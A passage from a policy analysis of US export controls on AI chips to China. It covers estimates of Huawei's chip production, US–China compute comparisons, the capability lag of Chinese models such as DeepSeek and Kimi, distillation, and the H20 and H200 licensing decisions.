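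Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. The last column of the table below converts each chip type to H100e using the speeds already given, counting a 910C as 0.77 of an H100.

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Units | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 330,000 |
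| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About two-fifths of Huawei's output in 2026 therefore still depends on foreign memory. Half the units use a slower substitute, which gives the 950PR only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei sells the 950PR for the part of inference in which a model processes the user's input, because that needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. The redesign is good evidence that the memory controls changed what Huawei could build. They would have done so sooner if Chinese companies hadn't had time to stockpile memory.

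IFP expects less computing power from Huawei. Its range for 2026, cited by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. A B300 has about 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so this is 210,000 to 540,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch's figure would fall inside that range if it excluded chips that use stockpiled foreign memory, so the stockpile may explain the difference.

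Nvidia, on Epoch's estimate, will ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e in 2026, about 25 times Huawei's output. To see what China could sustain alone, Epoch also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM and nothing else. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 = 197

By 2028 CXMT's expansion should reduce the first number to 11, but Nvidia's better chips should raise the second to 9, still leaving a gap of about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, the gap is smaller, at 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028.

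All these figures describe the chips' rated performance. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 77 percent according to their specifications. Software causes part of this gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a run.

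There are signs that Chinese AI hardware is improving. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Huawei can also link far more chips into one fast system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in the version due in late 2026. But any two chips in Nvidia's 72-chip system can communicate at full speed, while in Huawei's the speed depends on where the two chips are. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

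### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics say the controls gave China's chip companies the customers and the motive they had lacked. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China*, which draws on a market-research firm, argues in general terms that obstacles create a need to innovate. The sales figures are better evidence. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia, at least nominally, as the leading source of new AI computing power in China, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the H20 restriction.

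More customers may also help Huawei improve its products. Nvidia's software became good partly because demanding AI companies kept finding its faults. Chinese companies used to have little reason to do the same for Huawei, but now they do. Epoch thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though it says the process is only beginning.

The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and the next year its Made in China 2025 plan made self-sufficiency in chips a goal. Huawei released the first version of its AI-chip software in 2018. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that the state was subsidising the whole industry, from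 chips to applications. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips by keeping American ones out of important sectors, whatever Washington decides to sell.

These facts show that China would have tried to build the industry even without the 2022 rules, but not that it would have tried as hard or that Alibaba and ByteDance would have bought its products. Beijing's plans predate the 2022 rules, but they were partly a response to earlier American export controls, such as the supercomputer ban of 2015 and the Huawei listing of 2019.

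The chip controls raise demand for Huawei's chips by denying China Nvidia's, while the tool controls limit how many Huawei can make by denying equipment to SMIC and CXMT. Between 2022 and 2026 the limit on supply mattered more. McGuire notes that China could not make enough 910Cs to meet domestic demand. Extra orders therefore added little to Huawei's output, though they do pay for new factories, which take years to build. The objection is therefore weak for the years up to 2026 but could turn out to be right about 2030. On an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. This would be more than ten times its output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

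### China's compute against America's

Comparisons of Chinese and American computing power measure different things. In the table, the US share of "owned" compute covers only the five largest American owners.

| Date | What is compared | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Performance of known AI supercomputers | 15% of the world's | About 75% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) |
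| 2025 | Compute in new chips | Huawei: under 3% to 5% of Nvidia's | Nvidia | McGuire |
| End of 2025 | Owned compute, without smuggled or rented chips | Just over 5% of the world's | Over 70% | Epoch AI |
| 2022 to October 2026 | Where AI chips ended up | About 10% | 72% | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | Compute in new chips | Huawei: 0.88 million H100e | Nvidia: 23 million H100e | Epoch AI |
| Late 2026 | Compute for training AI | 1 | About 16 | IFP, in ServerNews |
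| 2027 (forecast) | Compute in new chips | Huawei: 1% to 2% of Nvidia's | Nvidia | McGuire |

The estimates of China's share of the world's compute in this section range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they differ in which chips they count as China's. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. In ChinaTalk's count, legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million, or about 6 percent of that total, which is close to Epoch's figure for owned compute. Adding smuggled chips and other Chinese companies' chips raises the share to 9 percent, close to the estimate from customs records. Adding rented chips raises it to 14 percent. The agreement gives the estimates some support, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch.

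The supercomputer figure differs from the others. It covers only systems that researchers could find in public sources, and China has become more secretive about its systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats Epoch's data on Chinese systems as lower bounds.

IFP's ratio of 16 applies to compute for training, and it must be based on a narrower count of China's compute than 4.6 million H100e. Sixteen times that count would be 74 million, but the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and Nvidia was set to add only 23 million in 2026. Google and Amazon also make their own chips, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

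Estimates of Huawei's production changed greatly in a short time. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire included 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, but Epoch later estimated that Huawei alone made that many. Officials underestimated Chinese output roughly fourfold, probably because they didn't allow for the foreign dies and memory that Huawei had stockpiled. McGuire's broader conclusion still holds, because he calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's compute.

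China's official figures are lower than outside estimates. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a national total of 788 exaflops (788,000 petaflops) at 16-bit precision in June 2025. An H100 delivers 0.99 petaflops, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China six months later equaled about 1.8 million H100s. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason not to report them, and the official total may also omit some private clusters.

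In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI companies do in training models and serving users, and how many chips that would take. His result, about 2.8 million H100e, matches ChinaTalk's earlier figure. But the match depends on an assumption he had to make, that the chips are busy only about 20 percent of the time. At 40 percent, his estimate would have been half as large.

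### How much is missing

Estimating how much computing power China was denied requires guessing how much it would have bought without the controls. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. If China had kept that share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would have had 4 to 5 million instead of 2.8 million, so the controls would have reduced its computing power by 30 to 44 percent.

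That is probably too high, because the 20 million include about 4 million H100e of Google's processors, which Google has mostly kept for its own data centres. Without them, the same shares give 3.2 to 4 million, and the loss falls to between 13 and 30 percent. China's share might also have shrunk for other reasons. American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire blames the lack of chips for most of this gap, but the six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, and they might not have been able to afford a fifth of the world's chips.

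The other uncertainty is ChinaTalk's range, which runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. China would have lost around half at the low end and little or nothing at the high end. These estimates are too uncertain to support a single figure, but I think a loss of between a tenth and a half of China's compute fits most of them. The loss inside China is larger, because rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, and larger still for the best chips in big clusters.

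Chinese developers say the shortage is real. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has since repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 technical paper on the V3.2 model. A writer who visited Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories for Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* came away with the same impression. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, about as much as ChinaTalk counts in all of China.

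Some in the industry disagree. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, though Huawei sells chips and has an interest in saying so. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips in stock to train several more generations of models. Lau and Liang may well both have been right about their own companies. Tencent had the money to stock up while sales were legal, while a smaller developer that needed chips later had to rent them, buy smuggled ones or use Huawei's.

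## From DeepSeek to the models of 2026: whether less compute meant weaker AI

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Within a week DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, which 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls the largest such loss in US stock market history.

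Many commentators took R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese AI by giving engineers a reason to use computing power more efficiently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argued the opposite a day later. The dispute is about the third link in the chain, whether developers with less compute build weaker AI.

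### The chips and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 language model, released in December 2024, further to solve problems. According to *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026), the company mainly used H800s that it had stockpiled before the rules tightened. The H800 is an H100 with slower connections between chips, and Nvidia could legally sell it in China until October 2023. R1 therefore showed what a good Chinese laboratory could do with chips that the first rule had failed to stop, but it is little evidence of what the same laboratory could have done without them.

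DeepSeek's claim about cost drew the most attention. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that the company reported training a model at the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculates this figure by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run, not salaries or DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost only $294,000.

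Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by AI for Less Suffering that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He said he couldn't be certain it did. If it did, the final training run would have occupied all those chips for only 56 hours, and DeepSeek could have used them the rest of the time to run experiments and serve users.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the data. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

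6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

At their peak 16-bit speed, the H800s could have done three times as many in the reported hours.

A model that uses only some of its parameters at a time is called a mixture of experts. A small part of the model, the router, picks which other parts process each token. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken 18 times as many operations. The design helps Chinese developers compensate for weaker chips, as Kumar and Sahu say, but Google researchers had already published a version of it in 2017. DeepSeek also had a reason to use computing power efficiently that was unrelated to US restrictions. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund, and Gregory Allen told Congress that DeepSeek's methods show the influence of the fund's earlier work on getting more speed from its computers.

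Amodei, who also wanted stricter controls, called V3 an expected point on a curve of falling costs. Epoch AI's estimates partly support his view of V3. The last column below shows Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Release | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 (speculative) | 130 |
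| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

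OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released six months after R1, took about as much compute to train and scored about the same. DeepSeek reached this level of efficiency first, but it was not unique to Chinese developers. The size of a single training run seems to matter surprisingly little within this range. Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as Alibaba's model of the same month and scored two points more. Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the compute. These figures leave out experiments, and the largest American ones are speculative, but they make it hard to argue that a developer needs the biggest cluster to stay close to the best models.

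The RAND commentary, which first appeared in The Wire China, defended the controls by arguing that DeepSeek had exploited gaps in the rules, including by using smuggled chips and legal ones that matched American performance. That is a criticism of how BIS wrote the rules, and it doesn't show whether tighter rules would have worked. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies, but rejected the claim that advanced AI doesn't need huge numbers of chips. DeepSeek's founder evidently rejected that claim too, since he had named the chip ban as his main problem.

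### How far behind

Epoch found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published by NIST in 2025, found that the company's models lagged behind the best American ones. In November 2025 CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

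In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and put it about eight months behind. It gave each model i a capability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and chose the values that best fitted all the results, assuming that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

Psychologists use the same method to compare students who sit exams of different difficulty. CAISI then rescaled the capability scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

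DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
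| Translating programs, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 nearly kept up on well-known public tests but fell far behind on the two that developers could not have seen in full. CAISI is in the same department as BIS and might have an interest in finding a large gap. But it committed to the tests before it had the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly.

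Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, looked much closer to the frontier. It ranked third in the world that month on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was a month and a half behind the US frontier on that index but about five months behind on Epoch's. Everyday coding and work with software tools make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index weights hard problems more heavily, and K3 did worse on Epoch's difficult mathematics test than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

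Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's annual AI Index found a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a similar finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that autumn, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model.

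Small percentages like these are hard to interpret, because once most models score above 90 on a test, the gap has to be small, however much the models might differ on harder tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of tests, because every test belongs to a particular era. Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in the autumn. By late November, the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American releases and the harder tests each caused part of the change in the gap, so it doesn't show that Chinese developers slowed down.

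Most estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones fall between four and eight months. The lowest come from comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI put that gap at four months on average since January 2026, but it only roughly matches the gap between the two countries, because some American companies also publish their weights and some Chinese companies don't. 80,000 Hours puts the gap between the countries at six and a half months.

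All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Matching today's best American model can take Chinese developers longer than that if progress at the frontier is speeding up. Scaling01 projected that they would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, after about 11 months. Comparing release dates also understates the gap, since Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement.

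### What the lag can't tell

Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the first chip rule, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Without any controls, Chinese developers might still have trailed by seven months, or they might have caught up.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the controls could have contributed. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every h months. A developer with 1/k of a rival's compute then reaches that level later by

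lag = h × log2(k)

Epoch's estimates give two crude values for h, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given capability to halve. The updated V3 came out two years after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of its compute, which makes h about nine months. It also came out nine months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used an eighth of that model's compute, which makes h about three months. Both values are probably too high, because V3 also scored better than the older models.

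The estimates in the previous section suggested that the controls reduced China's total compute by between a tenth and a half. If developers shrank their training runs in proportion, a loss of half would delay them by three to nine months, and a loss of a tenth by only two to six weeks. The controls could therefore account for all of the observed lag or for very little of it. By this calculation, a large shortage of chips can produce a modest delay because each further halving of compute adds the same three to nine months.

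Efficiency gains spread quickly, partly because developers publish their methods. Followers can also see from the leader's product that a goal is achievable, and can skip some of the failed attempts. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the most advanced chips. But the AI model that generated the synthetic text may be American.

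Distillation relies on such text. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The strong model's developer paid for the trial and error that led to good answers, and the imitator gets much of the benefit for the price of the questions. Compute used in the United States thus improves models in China without any chips being exported. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and other Chinese developers.

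The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters journalists also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for chips. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

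Rented and smuggled chips also make it harder to judge how much compute matters. Moonshot rents the computing power for training its models and prefers providers abroad, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters. If it trained K3 on restricted American chips in foreign data centres, the model is evidence that the controls leaked and poor evidence that compute doesn't matter, because Moonshot had the compute. The same goes for R1, which DeepSeek trained on H800s. V4 would be a better test if DeepSeek had trained it on Chinese chips, but Kumar and Sahu report that sources point to a mix of H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. DeepSeek did design V4 from the start to run on Chinese chips once trained.

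The Chinese companies also have much less money, which would hold them back even if they could buy any chip. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in the year covered by Stanford's report. But China's supply of talent helps its companies. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. An estimate of the effect of chips alone would have to adjust for both funding and talent.

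### Looking for a causal effect

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, reacted to major US policy announcements. To work on someone else's project there, a programmer usually makes a personal copy, called a fork. The researchers counted forks of projects related to large language models before and after the announcements, and compared Chinese developers with American ones.

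Interest in AI was rising everywhere, so if the announcements had no effect, forks should have risen about equally among Chinese and American projects. They rose by 0.143 per project per week among the Chinese projects and by 0.012 among the American ones, a difference of 0.131. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

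Attributing the difference to the controls assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful because so much else happened in that period. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule and didn't offer it in China, which gave Chinese programmers a separate reason to turn to open models. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. They also measure interest in open software, and a programmer who copies a project may never use it. The study supports the view that restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open and economical AI, but it can't show whether Chinese models became better or worse as a result.

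The November 2026 rule on rented chips may offer a better test, because it began on a known date and affects some companies more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If compute limits these companies, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than the other two in 2027. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months since July 2025. An unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, and that its next flagship might not appear until the middle of 2027. The source is close to a company that would like the rule relaxed, but the forecast is specific enough to check against Moonshot's release dates.

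The first reported delay shows how hard it will be to separate the causes. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but didn't. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain most of the delay up to then. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better American defences against distillation, but also thought the rule could push the release into 2027.

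Kyle Chan, whom Lin interviewed, expects the chip rule and the blocking of distillation to affect different stages of training. In pretraining, which takes most of the compute, a model acquires its general abilities from vast amounts of text. Developers then refine it for particular tasks in post-training, where answers from American models are most useful. Blocking distillation should therefore delay small updates first, while a shortage of chips should delay the next generation of large models. If Chan is right, researchers could look for the chip rule's effect in the timing of new models and ignore the updates between them.

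### One good model or many copies

Some supporters of the controls argue that they limit the amount of AI a country can use more than its quality, so the country's best model is a poor measure of its chip shortage. A developer can put its chips into one large training run and produce a model close to the frontier, but may then lack the chips to serve its users or to run thousands of copies as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own).

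The size of recent models makes this plausible. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware, K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, so just holding one copy takes 20 H100s. A company with 100,000 H100s could run at most 5,000 copies at once, and one with a million could run at most 50,000. Each copy can serve many users, but an agent that works for hours uses part of a copy's capacity the whole time. Scaling01 similarly argues that in a race or a war between the two countries, the number and speed of copies would matter as well as their test scores.

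Chinese AI companies have reportedly rationed access to their services. DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service after releasing R1. Christopher Miller, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), presumes that it lacked the chips to meet demand. He also cites a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, who said that a lack of advanced chips could slow the spread of AI by limiting supply or raising prices. Moonshot reportedly stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing K3, though the report comes from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*. Sudden demand can overwhelm any company for a few weeks, so these episodes are weaker evidence than a persistent shortage would be.

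Very large models are hard to run well on Chinese hardware, even with enough chips. Each model has to be spread over many chips, and Kumar and Sahu say the chips can spend up to half their time exchanging data. Slower links between the chips make these exchanges take longer, so adding chips doesn't increase output in proportion.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit a general shortage. Miller cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused. He thinks part of the reason may be heavy investment by state-owned companies, which have often managed their data centres very poorly. If so, a well-run developer could still be short of chips while chips elsewhere sat unused. But if the reports are right, China could get considerably more from the chips it has. The shortage also hasn't kept ordinary Chinese people from using AI. Tao (2026), in the state-run Global Times article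 *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026. But the estimate counts a person who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs ten agents all day, so it doesn't measure how much people use AI.

Foreign demand for Chinese models is a poor guide too. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese. Because anyone can download open weights, companies outside China can run these models on their own chips. This gives Chinese developers influence but no extra computing power for their own agents or research.

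The effect on experiments may be the most important, but there is very little public evidence about it. Researchers test a new idea by training many small models before they risk a large run. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips has to test fewer ideas at a time or use smaller models, which give less reliable results. DeepSeek might have needed many more experiments to build V3 if its rivals had not published so much of their research. With too few chips for experiments, Chinese laboratories would find some ideas late or never try them, and benchmarks don't measure this.

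## Sales reopened, January 2025 to mid-2026

In January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest US chip control to that point. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips worldwide but exempted trusted buyers. Companies from 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. Most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year outside the quota. Licence applications for China and the rest of Country Group D:5 still faced a presumption of denial.

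The rule covered neutral countries because a Chinese company might obtain chips through them that it could not buy directly, and a quota limits how many chips can be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also controlled model weights, but only for the most powerful closed models. A rival that obtains such a model does not have to pay to train one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026, so its effect on diversion can't be known. The administration wanted American chips to fill the data centres of neutral countries before Chinese chips did,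 and within two months it was making a similar argument about China.

### The H20 and the rare-earth magnets

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that was ending, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

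The government reversed the decision in July. *House CCP Committee's Chair* (Saleem, 2025) reports that the chairman of the House committee on China objected that the H20 was a powerful chip that had helped companies like DeepSeek rise, while the White House's AI adviser defended the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of a trade deal over magnets, a reason unrelated to the chip's capabilities.

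The magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China does almost all of the world's refining of several of them. Samarium magnets keep their strength at high temperatures, so manufacturers use them in missiles and combat aircraft. On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for samarium, six other rare earths and magnets that contain them. In July the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth mining company. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that one supplier of drone parts to the US military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets elsewhere, and that a trader had offered samarium at 60 times its usual price.

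China's restrictions therefore impose a military cost on the United States, but the chip controls caused only part of it. China imposed the April measures in response to Trump's tariffs. A ban in December 2024 is a clearer case of retaliation over chips. The day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China stopped exporting antimony, gallium (used in radar) and germanium (used in night-vision lenses) to the United States. It also banned exports of all dual-use goods to American military users.

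In October 2025 China went further, announcing that it would generally refuse rare earths to foreign militaries and would review case by case any exports for advanced chipmaking or for AI with potential military uses. Much of the policy copied the American rules, including a claim to control foreign-made products that contained small amounts of Chinese material. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licensing in force. The United States suspended a new rule extending the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries of the companies on it.

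Delayed orders and high prices show that the Chinese controls hurt some American suppliers, but not that any US unit went without a weapon it needed. The public evidence that these controls had a military effect is about as thin as it is for the chip controls. But the threat they posed was serious enough to make Washington bargain over measures it had justified on national-security grounds.

In August 2025 the government began issuing H20 licences, and Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay it 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they sold under licence. The payment had no obvious connection with the military argument, since it did not change what the chips could be used for. It was also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed to a law that bars BIS from charging fees for licences. By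 late August the government had published no rule for collecting the money. It would have collected little, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, 15 percent of which is $7.5 million.

### The H200 and the 25 percent charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Nvidia had asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval To Sell H200 AI Chips In China* cites a person familiar with the matter who described the H200 as a compromise. The H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20.

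This time the government wanted 25 percent and found a firmer legal basis for collecting it. If Nvidia first brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, the government can charge a tariff on the import instead of taxing the export. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the White House imposed this tariff on 14 January 2026, using the same performance thresholds as the export rule that took effect the next day.

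The export rule does not mention the tariff, but it requires chips to pass through the United States to qualify for easier license review. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial.

### The ceiling of January 2026

The rule did not remove the licence requirement. It told officials to review applications case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and it seems to have drawn the limits around the AMD chip, which performs about 1,307 trillion operations a second at 16 bits:

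1,307 × 16 = 20,912

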